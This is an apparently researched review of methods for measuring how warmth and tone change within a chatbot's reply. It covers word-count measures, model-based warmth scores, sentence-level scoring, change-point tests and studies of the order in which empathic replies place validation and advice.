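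LIWC scores for warmth can rise as replies become less considerate. Won and Hu put 600 questions from an advice forum to eight models. In one condition, a model answered in another language and then translated its answer into English. In the other, it answered in English while posing as a native speaker of that language. The posing models used more words for affiliation, helping and positive tone, but GPT-4o judged their replies less "socially attuned", meaning less attentive to the recipient's feelings and relationships. Claude Sonnet 5 also rated them lower, on a smaller set. No people rated the replies, so it's unclear whether readers would agree with the two models. All the scores describe whole replies, so they don't show how tone shifts within one.

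One pair of replies, about unequal finances in a couple, suggests why the two measures conflict. The first reply acknowledges that inequality can cause "tension, insecurity, and conflict" and recommends listening. The second recommends open communication and a shared budget. LIWC's summary score for positive tone was 1 for the first and 55 for the second, but GPT-4o rated the first higher for attunement, at 5 out of 5 compared with 4. Naming what is wrong often helps to show sympathy, and it takes negative words. A reply could therefore become warmer at the end while its positive-tone score falls.

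### SocioT Warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the results of their warmth training with SocioT Warmth, which Cheng and colleagues had introduced. It doesn't need a list of warm words. Instead, it uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare close and distant speakers. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Put "The friend said" in front of the text.
2. Have GPT-2 calculate the probability of the whole string, by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it.
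3. Do the same with "The stranger said".
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

The result is a log-likelihood ratio:

*T*(*s*) = log [ *P*<sub>close</sub>(*s*) / *P*<sub>distant</sub>(*s*) ]

Here *s* is the text. The full version adds up the probabilities for four close speakers (friend, lover, mentor, idol) and for four distant ones (stranger, enemy, examiner, dictator). It averages each probability over 100 runs and uses only the first 300 characters of the text. The score is about 0.69 if the text is twice as probable with the close speakers, and about −0.69 if it is half as probable. Because each probability covers the speaker's phrase as well as the text, a score of zero isn't exactly neutral. This matters less when comparing two passages, since the phrases are the same for both.

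To validate the measure, four students who knew the project labelled 60 model outputs and 60 web texts as warm or cold. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.4. The texts that most of them called warm had significantly higher average scores. This is decent evidence that SocioT Warmth can distinguish groups of texts, but it doesn't show that any single text's score is accurate.

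The score also depends on topic. One model output that scored as warm was "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?", and one that scored as cold was "This election used FPTP." The first is the kind of thing friends discuss, but it isn't affectionate. A reply that moved from money to feelings might score higher at the end even if its tone stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues also found that "you" and positive words were among the LIWC categories most strongly associated with high warmth scores, so a shift in both SocioT Warmth and a count of "you" does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

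The 300-character limit is the biggest obstacle to measuring a tone shift. In the café reply, the first 300 characters end before the first warm sentence, so the standard score doesn't reflect any of the warmth that follows. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, replies averaged 877 characters before the warmth training and 734 after. If the researchers kept the limit, their scores covered less than half of a typical reply.

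### Rating intimacy

Pei and Jurgens (2020), in *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, started from human judgements instead. Two annotators picked the most and least intimate question from sets of four, mostly taken from Reddit. Picking both settles five of the six possible comparisons within a set. The researchers used thousands of these choices to score 2,397 questions for intimacy on a scale from −1 to 1.

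They then trained several models to predict the scores of new questions. A model that used only counts of words and short phrases reached a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, and one that used only topics reached 0.62. A neural language model that processes words in context reached 0.87, so simple counts seem to lose a lot of information. But the neural model's correlation fell to 0.67 on questions from books, 0.66 on Twitter and 0.52 on films. It could easily do worse on chatbot replies, which are further from its training data.

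A list of warm words would also probably miss some of the cues. Questions containing swear words or hedges, such as "What might be your best childhood memory?", tended to be more intimate. But an intimate question isn't necessarily warm, such as "How often do you drink alone?" on a medical form.

*SemEval 2023 Task 9* (2022), a later and larger project, presents 13,372 tweets in ten languages. According to *tmn at SemEval-2023 Task 9* (2023), an entry in the resulting competition, the tweets were rated for intimacy from 1 to 5, and the test included four languages absent from the training data. The tweets averaged roughly 20 to 30 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Models trained on them might therefore suit single sentences better than SocioT Warmth does, though a sentence from a reply, unlike a tweet, usually isn't complete in itself.

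### The classifiers in the ChatGPT study

OpenAI and MIT have measured signs of closeness on a much larger scale. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier is a narrow question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure, so this is a form of model judging. Five classifiers look at a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness. The other twenty look for specific cues, and six of these concern the chatbot's messages. They include:

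- **Pet names:** whether the chatbot calls the user something like "honey" or "sweetie".
- **Personal questions:** whether the message contains a personal question or a "significant degree of interest in the user".
- **Expressions of desire:** whether the chatbot wants a particular outcome. "I wish you would tell me more about your day" counts, but "I hope you have a great day!" doesn't, because it is a generic good wish.

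The café reply's "I hope you'll be gentle with yourself" falls somewhere between the last two examples. The system might also never check it for specific cues, because to save computing it checks for a specific cue only if a related broad classifier has already flagged the conversation. Otherwise it records the cue as absent, so a warm ending in a conversation about budgets could easily go uncounted.

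The model scored whole conversations for ChatGPT's ordinary users, but individual messages for a randomised trial with 981 participants. In the trial, one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. Phang and colleagues tested a correction that estimates how often a random sample of a conversation's messages would include a flagged one. If one message out of 20 is flagged and each sample has five messages, the corrected score is 0.25 instead of 1. Neither method shows where in a message a cue occurs.

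Strong cues were rare for most people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, while a few triggered some classifiers in more than half. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did.

The trial, which assigned people to text or voice at random, found no such advantage for voice. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report average rates from another set of classifiers:

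| Classifier | Text | Engaging voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic responses | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Validation of feelings | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The engaging voice was instructed to be "spirited" and the other voice to be "formal". The engaging voice's higher rates suggest that the classifiers respond to tone. Text may have scored highest partly because written replies tend to be longer, which leaves more room for an empathetic sentence. One such sentence may be enough for a classifier to flag the reply.

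### Markers in other languages

English has one "you" for friends and strangers, but many languages don't. Spanish speakers typically use *tú* with friends and *usted* with someone older or senior (Salvador, Orvell and colleagues, 2022, *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*). A switch from *usted* to *tú* partway through a chatbot's reply would be a clear sign of a tone shift, and English has no equivalent.

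Counting these forms takes more than a word list. Spanish speakers often drop the pronoun, so "Estás feliz cuando celebras un cumpleaños" means "You are happy when you celebrate a birthday" without containing any word for "you". The verb endings mark the familiar form. The possessive *su* can mean "his", "her", "its", "their" or a polite "your", and *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022) leaves annotators to work out the meaning from context.

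The familiar form isn't always a sign of closeness either, since a chatbot that uses *tú* may be stating a general rule. When Salvador and colleagues asked Spanish speakers about social norms without using a pronoun in the question, 21% of responses used a generic *tú* form and about 1% used a generic *usted* form.

Won and Hu's study covered 12 languages besides English, but they measured every reply in English, and translation removes the difference between familiar and formal address. Their instructions addressed the models formally in Spanish ("Responda") and familiarly in Italian ("Rispondi"). The models may have copied that level of formality, but the English versions wouldn't show it. The instructions also asked for only the direct answer, which probably discouraged greetings and friendly closings.

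### Scoring a single sentence

To follow tone through a reply, one has to apply these measures to short stretches of text, and they become much less dependable. The three warm sentences of the café reply show what happens to a count:

| Sentence | Second-person words | All words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can tell how much this café means to you, and I know that's a hard number to read." | 1 | 19 | 5% |
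| "I hope you'll be gentle with yourself while you think it over." | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| "I'm here whenever you'd like to go through your figures again." | 2 | 11 | 18% |

The first sentence focuses most on the user's feelings but has the lowest share of closeness words. The share in the conventional closing offer is more than three times as high. Because the sentences are so short, a single "you" changes the share by 5 to 9 percentage points.

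SocioT Warmth has a similar weakness because every token raises or lowers the score, so one or two words can decide the total for a short sentence. Putting "The friend said" before a sentence from the middle of a reply also makes GPT-2 treat that sentence as the start of a remark. Phang and colleagues' classifiers receive the earlier messages as context, but their instructions allow the model to answer no if a message is extremely short.

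A sentence on its own may not show whether "you" means the user or people in general. "You lose money for months before things improve" could be a prediction about the user's café or a remark about any café, and only the surrounding sentences can show which.

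## Scoring each sentence and locating the change

The researcher splits the reply into sentences, has a model or a person score each one for warmth, and keeps the scores in order. A score for one sentence isn't very reliable, but the sequence can reveal a change of tone that an overall score hides. Statisticians have standard methods for finding a change in such a sequence. A related approach labels each sentence by what it does, such as comforting or advising.

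The table below shows an invented score for each sentence of the café reply, from 1 (detached) to 5 (warm).

| | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitting out the café would take about $14,000 of the $42,000 in savings. | 1 |
| 2 | That would leave $28,000. | 1 |
| 3 | Rent, stock and wages would then cost about $9,000 a month. | 2 |
| 4 | Takings would probably average about $5,000 a month. | 1 |
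| 5 | The remaining savings would cover the shortfall for seven months. | 1 |
| 6 | I can tell how much this café means to you, and I know that's a hard number to read. | 4 |
| 7 | I hope you'll be gentle with yourself while you think it over. | 4 |
| 8 | I'm here whenever you'd like to go through your figures again. | 5 |

The third sentence is no warmer than its neighbours, and its score of 2 represents the small errors that any judge makes. The closing offer has the top score. A judge might well score it that high, even though such offers are weak evidence of a reply's tone.

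### Measuring consistency within a reply

*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) scores chatbot replies sentence by sentence to detect when a model slips out of an assigned persona, which a single score for the whole reply can miss. In one example, GPT-4o wrote two short essays as someone who was neither extrovert nor introvert. The first stays neutral throughout, describing an unremarkable day. The second is neutral only on average, because it swings between delight in company and a wish to be alone.

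The study gave 12 models 15 personas, each high, neutral or low on one of five personality traits, such as agreeableness. The models answered interview questions, wrote essays about imagined situations and wrote Facebook posts. GPT-4o then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for the persona's trait, leaving out sentences that revealed nothing about it.

Six people checked GPT-4o's scoring on 250 pairs of sentences by choosing the sentence in each pair that showed more of the trait. Their rank correlation with GPT-4o (Kendall's tau) was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the trait, which corresponds to agreeing on the order of roughly 84% to 88% of pairs. This is good evidence that a model can rank sentences, but the check tested personality traits rather than warmth, and it left out pairs that GPT-4o had scored equally.

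The models were davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, three versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Mistral 7B. Newer models have replaced all twelve, so the study's method is now more useful than its results.

Shin and colleagues calculate three measures from the sentence scores. The first is accuracy, the share of sentences that fit the persona:

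accuracy = *k* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number whose scores fall in the right part of the scale. Scores below 2.33 count as low, scores of 3.67 or more count as high, and the rest are neutral.

The second measure is internal consistency, which describes how much the scores vary within one reply:

internal consistency = 1 − *SD* × 2 / (max − min)

*SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, and max and min are the ends of the scale, 5 and 1. The result is 1 if every sentence has the same score, and 0 if half the sentences score 1 and half score 5.

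The third measure, retest consistency, compares several replies to the same prompt:

retest consistency = 2 × (1 − *D* / (max − min)) − 1

*D* is the average "earth mover's distance" between two replies, which is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one reply's mix of scores into the other's. Two replies with identical mixes get 1, and a reply of all 1s compared with a reply of all 5s gets −1.

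The café reply has an average score of 2.375 and a standard deviation of about 1.58, so its internal consistency is 1 − 1.58 × 2/4, or about 0.21. If the same eight scores came in the order 1, 4, 1, 5, 1, 4, 2, 1, the reply would switch repeatedly between detachment and warmth, but its internal consistency would still be 0.21. The other two measures are also unaffected by order. For a persona meant to be detached, five of the eight sentences fit in either order, so the accuracy is 0.63 both times. And if a chatbot produced the first order on one run and the second on the next, its retest consistency would be a perfect 1. These measures can show that tone varies within a reply, but not whether it rises, falls or alternates.

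GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the persona and the task:

| Persona's level on the trait | Interview | Essay | Facebook post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Its internal consistency was also highest in the interviews, at 0.81, compared with 0.68 in the essays and 0.73 in the posts. The interview questions referred directly to the trait, which may have cued the model's persona.

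Agreeableness is probably the closest of the five traits to warmth. When GPT-4o played someone neither agreeable nor disagreeable, its sentences averaged 3.50 for agreeableness in the interviews and 4.58 in the posts. When it played a disagreeable person, its accuracy fell from 0.81 in the interviews to 0.47 in the posts. Shin and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pulls models towards socially desirable traits. If so, a chatbot told to write in a detached tone might still write some warm sentences, though the study doesn't show where in a reply they would appear.

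The study also gives some evidence that a persona doesn't fade as a reply gets longer. GPT-4o's essays averaged about 15 sentences and its posts about 24, but internal consistency across the study was only weakly related to the number of sentences, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.12. A direct test would compare early sentences with late ones.

### Finding the best split

Change-point detection does use the order. Its simplest version assumes that a series has one average before some point and a different average after it, and looks for the point that fits best:

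1. Choose a place to split the series, such as after the first sentence.
2. Calculate the average score on each side.
3. Subtract each score from the average for its own side, square the differences and add them up.
4. Repeat this for every possible split, and keep the one with the smallest total.

As the lecture notes *Detection of change points in a time series* explain, this is also the most likely change point if the scores vary around their averages according to a normal distribution. With no split at all, the total squared error is 19.9 for both orders of the café scores. The seven possible splits give these totals:

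| Split after sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café reply as written | 17.7 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 9.8 | **1.5** | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Same scores, reordered | **17.7** | 19.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 17.8 | **17.7** |

With the scores in their original order, splitting the reply after the fifth sentence removes almost all of the error. The average score is 1.2 before the split and 4.3 after it, so the method finds both where the shift happens and its direction. With the scores reordered, no split reduces the error much, and the best one only separates the first or last sentence from the rest.

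Many programs use an equivalent quantity, the CUSUM statistic:

*C* = √(*a* × *b* / *n*) × |difference between the two averages|

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of sentences on each side of the split, and *n* is the total. For the café reply, *C* is √(5 × 3 / 8) × 3.13, or about 4.29. Its square, 18.4, is the amount by which the split reduced the error. Under this formula, a change is easier to detect when it is large and has many sentences on both sides.

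### What eight sentences can show

The method always produces a best split, even for a reply with no shift, so a researcher needs to know how good a split could arise by chance. A shuffle test can estimate this. The researcher puts the same scores in many random orders, finds the best split for each, and counts how often it is at least as good as the original order's.

The eight café scores can be arranged in 840 distinguishable orders. In 30 of them, the three warm sentences are together at one end, so the best split is as good as in the original. The p-value is therefore 30/840, or about 0.036. For the reordered reply, all 840 orders do at least as well, so there is no evidence of a shift. A computer can check every order when there are so few sentences. For longer series, programs usually rely on random samples of the orders, so the p-value can vary a little between runs. In the software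 manual *Single change*, ten runs on the same series of 11 numbers gave p-values from 0.002 to 0.006.

The café reply shows about as clear a shift as one could invent, but it only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest p-value an eight-sentence reply can get on this test is one in 35, and that requires four sentences on each side of the change. Packing the café arithmetic into three longer sentences would leave six scores and a p-value of 0.1, although the tone would be the same. A reply with three warm sentences at the end would need at least 12 sentences in total to get below 0.01. The stricter threshold matters in a large study, because up to 50 of 1,000 replies with no shift could pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. It would be safer to test whether warmth tends to rise across hundreds of replies than to rely on the result for any one of them.

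Changing a single score can also move the split. If the judge had given the fifth sentence a 3 instead of a 1, the best split would have been after the fourth sentence. Asking a judge directly where the tone shifts may not solve this problem, since Sato's judges were inconsistent about the location.

A subtle change can be hard to locate even in a series much longer than a chatbot's reply. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) describes a test of its method on a series of 1,000 film reviews whose sentiment changed after the 400th. When the reviews went from all positive to all negative, the method narrowed the change to two positions with 95% confidence. When they went from 60% positive to 40% positive, it could only place the change between the 326th and the 463rd review.

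Passing a shuffle test doesn't prove that the tone changed suddenly. A reply that warmed up steadily, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, would have a p-value of one in 35, slightly lower than the café reply's, and the method would report a shift after the fourth sentence even though there isn't one. A single split also fits poorly when the tone changes twice, as in a reply with a friendly greeting, six dry sentences and a friendly sign-off. If those score 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, the best split only reduces the error from 13.5 to 7.7. Some methods allow several change points, but each additional one needs evidence from the same few sentences.

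The shuffle test also assumes that, without a shift, every order of the sentences would be equally likely. But neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic, and a chatbot writes each one as a continuation of the last, so warm sentences could cluster without any overall shift in tone. *Single Changepoint Procedures* (2025) warns that ignoring this kind of dependence between neighbouring values can easily lead to mistakes. It might be better to compare the reply with real replies by the same model to similar questions, since their sentences would have the same tendency to cluster.

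### Emotion arcs

Researchers have long tracked feeling through stories. An emotion arc is a series of scores showing how positive or negative a text is, or how much of a given emotion it expresses, from beginning to end. In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) calculated arcs for 1,327 books, most of them fiction. They found six common shapes, including a steady rise ("rags to riches") and a fall followed by a rise ("man in a hole"). The café reply would fit the steady rise.

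Arcs depend on smoothing, or averaging scores over a stretch of text so that individual errors cancel out. Reagan and colleagues scored words from a list and averaged the scores over windows of 10,000 words, because such lists usually do worse than chance on single sentences. Even in a novel, this hides emotional moments that last only a sentence or a paragraph. The café reply has fewer than 100 words, so a window that size is far too long to locate a change within it.

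A smaller window can make a sudden shift look gradual. Averaging the café scores three at a time gives 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 2.0, 3.0, 4.3. This removes the noise in the third sentence, along with the jump from 1 to 4. Smoothing can also make a single warm sentence look like a longer warm passage. If one sentence scores 5 and all its neighbours score 1, three averages in a row are 2.3.

Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, measured how much an emotion arc needs to be smoothed by averaging neighboring scores. They compared automatic arcs with arcs based on human ratings for tweets, reviews and other short texts. For Spanish and Arabic tweets, arcs based on word lists had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with the human arcs without averaging, and at least 0.98 when each average included 200 or more tweets. A chatbot's reply is too short for averages that large,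 but more accurate scoring reduces the need for them. On English tweets, the neural model RoBERTa reached 0.96 without any averaging. For a short reply, it therefore seems better to improve the sentence scores than to smooth them.

Arcs can also follow a conversation. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 10-word window to compare real therapy sessions with ones written by a language model. The real counsellors' language varied more in how positive and how intense it was. These arcs span whole sessions, so they don't show what happens within one reply.

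### The closest studies of single replies

A search in December 2026 found no study that uses change-point detection, or an arc of sentence scores, to measure how warmth changes within a single chatbot reply. Some researchers have the necessary sentence-level data but combine it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes using a classifier to score every sentence of a message for emotion, then averaging the scores with more weight on longer sentences, which loses their order.

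Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, come close to measuring how emotion changes within a reply. They had Llama 3.2 3B write 200 replies to people in emotional situations and recorded the model's internal activity at every token. The activity generally matched the user's emotion less closely towards the end of the reply. But the replies were only one or two sentences long, and a weaker match with a user's anger could mean the reply was becoming warmer, calmer or more neutral.

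Change-point detection has worked well on the related problem of finding which parts of a document were written by a person and which by a language model. *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence for how likely it is to be a model's work, then looks for changes in the series. Short sentences have noisier scores, so the paper's improved method gives them less weight. In the café reply, the 19-word sentence about what the café means to the user would count more than the 11-word closing offer. The paper's mathematical guarantee applies only if the change is large enough, and the shortest stretch long enough, to stand out from the noise, and three warm sentences at the end of a reply are a short stretch.

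In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for change points within single replies by GPT-3.5, though they tracked the model's likely final answer rather than its tone. At each token of a reply, they had the model write many alternative continuations and recorded the answers these led to. They then used a statistical model to test whether the mix of answers ever changed abruptly. In one reply, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it suddenly switched to Mia Sara.

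A researcher could apply the same method to tone, because it works with any measurable feature of the continuations. They could stop the café reply at each token, have the chatbot finish it many times and score how warm the endings are. If most endings were warm even when the reply was stopped at the first word, the user's message had probably already made a warm ending likely. If they became warm only after the chatbot had written "seven months", the bad news probably prompted the change.

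## The order of warmth and advice in supportive replies

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how chatbots order their replies. The researchers labelled what each part of a reply does, and compared 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people, all to online posts from people seeking support. Most of the models' replies acknowledged the person's feelings first and turned to advice later, roughly the reverse of the café reply. The labels show the order within a single reply, but they don't measure how warm each phrase sounds.

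### Ten tactics

The researchers sorted supportive language into ten "tactics". The examples below are invented, and the letters are the study's abbreviations for the seven tactics most relevant here.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "Oh no, I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be nervous about this." |
| Empowerment | E | "You're more than capable of running a café." |
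| Paraphrasing | P | "You've been dreaming about this for years." |
| Reappraisal | R | "A delay isn't a failure." |
| Advice | A | "Ask the landlord for a shorter lease." |
| Information | I | "Cafés usually need a food licence." |
| Self-disclosure | | "I went through this when I left my job." |
| Assistance | | "I'm happy to look over the lease." |
| Questioning | | "How does your partner feel about it?" |

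A sentence can contain more than one tactic, so the annotators labelled parts of sentences. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. No phrase could have two labels, and consecutive pieces of advice counted as one.

The three annotators agreed fairly well about which tactics a sentence contained, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about whole sequences. Turning one annotator's sequence into another's took an average of 3.68 changes, in sequences that averaged 10.6 tactics, so the broad order is more reliable than the details. The researchers also dropped four rare tactics, including thanks and pet names, so some of the warmest language has no label.

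### The two studies

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each replied to 101 Reddit posts on subjects such as relationships, work and mental health. Twenty-seven people with a psychology background wrote another 290 replies. Human annotators labelled all the replies.

A separate group of 500 people rated these replies for empathy from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models do well because they have learned a popular template. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Testing it would require showing people the same reply with its parts in a different order.

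The second study checked whether the pattern held in new material. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies to a new set of 1,000 posts. For comparison, the researchers took the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies in the second study. On the first study's replies, its labels had an average F1 score of 0.70 against the human labels, where 1 is perfect. It identified advice well (0.84) but was much worse at validation (0.59) and emotional expression (0.57), so the second study is least reliable on some of the tactics that matter most for warmth.

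### Turning a reply into letters

Each reply is coded as a string of letters, with repeats counted once. In the café reply, the five sentences of arithmetic therefore become a single I. "I can tell how much this café means to you" is P, and "I know that's a hard number to read" is V. "I hope you'll be gentle with yourself" is probably X, since the study's codebook classifies hopes as emotional expression. The closing offer of help is coded as assistance, so the full sequence is I, P, V, X, assistance.

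The researchers then looked for common sequences using regular expressions, which are formulas for finding patterns in text. This one describes how most of the models' replies begin:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

It has four parts:

- `^X?` means that the reply may start with one emotional expression, but doesn't have to.
- `[PV]+` means that one or more tactics must follow, each of them paraphrasing or validation.
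- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one statement of empowerment.
- `[AIP]+` requires one or more tactics from advice, information and paraphrasing.

The café reply doesn't match the pattern because its string starts with I, and a match can't start with I. If its sixth and seventh sentences came first, the string would be P, V, X, I and the offer, and the pattern would match the first four of these five tactics. The study calls the share of tactics matched the pattern's coverage within the reply, which here would be 80%.

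The full template adds `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+` to the opening, so stretches of reassurance or reappraisal alternate with more advice. A reply also matches if it stops at the end of an earlier stretch.

| Writer | Replies matching the opening | Coverage of those replies | Replies matching the full template | Coverage of those replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | | |
| People with a psychology background | 61% | 47% | 40% | 82% |
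| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 50% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 58% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 60% | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 45% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 55% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 36% | 60% | 81% |

The researchers developed the template on the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test. The models' match rates fell from 83–90% in the first study to 60–83% in the second, with the biggest drop between the two versions of Qwen. Labelling error may explain some of the drop. The template still fits most of the models' replies and very few of the Reddit comments.

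The two human groups differ too much for either to be a simple baseline. The writers in the first study were told to answer as a close friend and given a hint that they might identify the narrator's feelings first. The Reddit commenters had no such hint, and 68% of them described an experience of their own, a tactic the template leaves out. None of the models in the first study described a personal experience.

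### How much a match shows

The full template barely restricts the order of tactics after the opening. Its later stretches allow seven tactics between them, and any sequence of those seven can be split into alternating stretches, so a reply that matches the opening and then uses only these tactics will always match the full template. The high match rates therefore show how the models' replies begin, and that they rarely include questions, offers of help or personal stories. They give little information about the order of what follows the opening.

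A reply can match even the opening without giving advice, because paraphrasing can fill either the warm part or the practical part. A reply made up only of validation followed by paraphrasing would match. In the second study, 55% of Llama 3.3's replies contained advice and 20% contained information, so at most 75% contained either. The opening matched 88%, so at least 13% of the replies matched without any advice or information. The problem is much smaller in the first study, where 89% to 99% of the models' replies contained advice.

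The coverage figures suggest that the tone often alternates. If the models' replies began warmly and then stayed practical, the opening would cover nearly all of each reply it matched. It covered only 50% to 60% of the tactics in the first study and 36% to 55% in the second. Most of the rest fits the longer template, so reassurance, encouragement or reappraisal must often interrupt the advice, and a single shift point would describe such a reply poorly.

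For example, one GPT-4 Turbo reply to someone whose anger at a video game has led to self-harm opens with "I'm really sorry to hear that" and calls the user's passion for the game understandable. It then gives six numbered suggestions, including time limits and breathing exercises, with a reminder among them that "it's okay to lose". After the list, it adds "You're not alone in this" and mentions that help is available.

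The template covers 80.8% of the tactics in that reply and misses the ending. Every incomplete match misses the ending, because matches always start at the first letter. The template is therefore least informative about the end of a reply, where a late turn to warmth would appear. The labels could still be used to study endings by comparing the share of validation, empowerment and emotional expression in the first and last thirds of each reply, but Gueorguieva and colleagues don't report this comparison.

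### Whether advice is detached

Advice isn't necessarily detached, either. Gueorguieva and colleagues class it as a form of empathic concern, reasoning that caring about people leads us to help them. Advice can be worded impersonally, as in "Consider setting time limits for your gaming sessions", or very warmly, as in "Please call your sister tonight, I don't want you to be alone with this".

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply by a small Qwen3 model that contains the sentence "Take care of yourself, even if it's just a little at a time." The study's automatic labeller labels this sentence as advice, although it's very close to the café reply's wish that the user be gentle with themselves. A reply could therefore move from validation to advice with hardly any change in tone.

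An even smaller Qwen3 model, answering the same burnt-out user, begins with "You're not alone in this, and it's okay to feel stuck". It then suggests writing feelings down or talking to a friend, and ends by repeating "You're not alone in this." The reply is warm at the start and the end, and the middle isn't especially cold.

The evidence suggests that when someone asks these models for support, the replies usually address feelings first and practical matters later, often with more reassurance along the way. Measuring how far the tone cools in between would require scoring each labelled phrase for warmth as well.

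### Repetition across a conversation

Zhan and colleagues' labeller may be useful for that because it works on single sentences. It has ten classifiers, one for each tactic, built on a small Llama model. Each classifier receives the full reply as context and predicts whether one sentence contains its tactic. The average F1 score was 0.80, with questions the easiest to detect (0.94) and reappraisal the hardest (0.59). The test sentences all came from human writers, so the score may not hold for chatbots' sentences. The labeller also doesn't record whether validation or advice came first when one sentence contains both.

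The study's main finding is that chatbots repeat their tactics across a conversation more than people do. The researchers measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one message appears again in the same speaker's next message. It was between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, compared with 0.27 for people supporting each other. A user who gets validation and advice in one chatbot reply is therefore quite likely to get both again in the next.

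This comparison favours the humans somewhat. Their messages averaged about 21 words and two tactics, which leaves little to repeat. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their messages, and anything that common will recur often even if each message is written independently. But length may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers found that a tactic's presence in one message made it much more likely in the model's next message, while for people it made little difference.

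It's not clear how much users mind. In 69 conversations, people were less willing to use a chatbot again if its tactics were stickier (r = −0.29, p = 0.017). Of eight such correlations, only this one was statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Training can reduce the repetition. Zhan and colleagues rewarded two small Qwen3 models for empathy and for using different tactics from the previous message. Stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.42 in the larger model but stayed at 0.51 in the smaller one. A model judge rated both as more empathic after training.

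### Instructions and newer models

The prompt may explain much of the order of warmth and advice within a reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues told the models to act as a peer supporter and write an "appropriate and empathic response", so a warm opening is unsurprising. They also asked the models, but not the human writers, for 100 to 150 words. This could have discouraged long endings, although several models went over the limit, with GPT-4 Turbo averaging 234 words.

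Developers sometimes specify the order. The instructions for *MindTailor* (2026), an emotional support system, require the model to validate the person's feelings before giving any advice and to "Close with warmth". A reply that turns practical in the middle and warm again at the end could do so simply because the developers asked for it. Evaluation can also encourage a particular order. The judge in Zhan and colleagues' study had guidance that included "Validate First, Solve Later", so anyone using that judge to choose between models would probably favour ones that begin warmly.

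A chatbot's role can change the pattern. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot that helps people reflect. Its most common type of message, at 30%, combined restatement, validation and an open question, with no advice. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra play therapists and found that they relied heavily on questions, which were rare in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study. Planning of practical steps became more common as the sessions went on, but the study didn't record the order of moves within each message.

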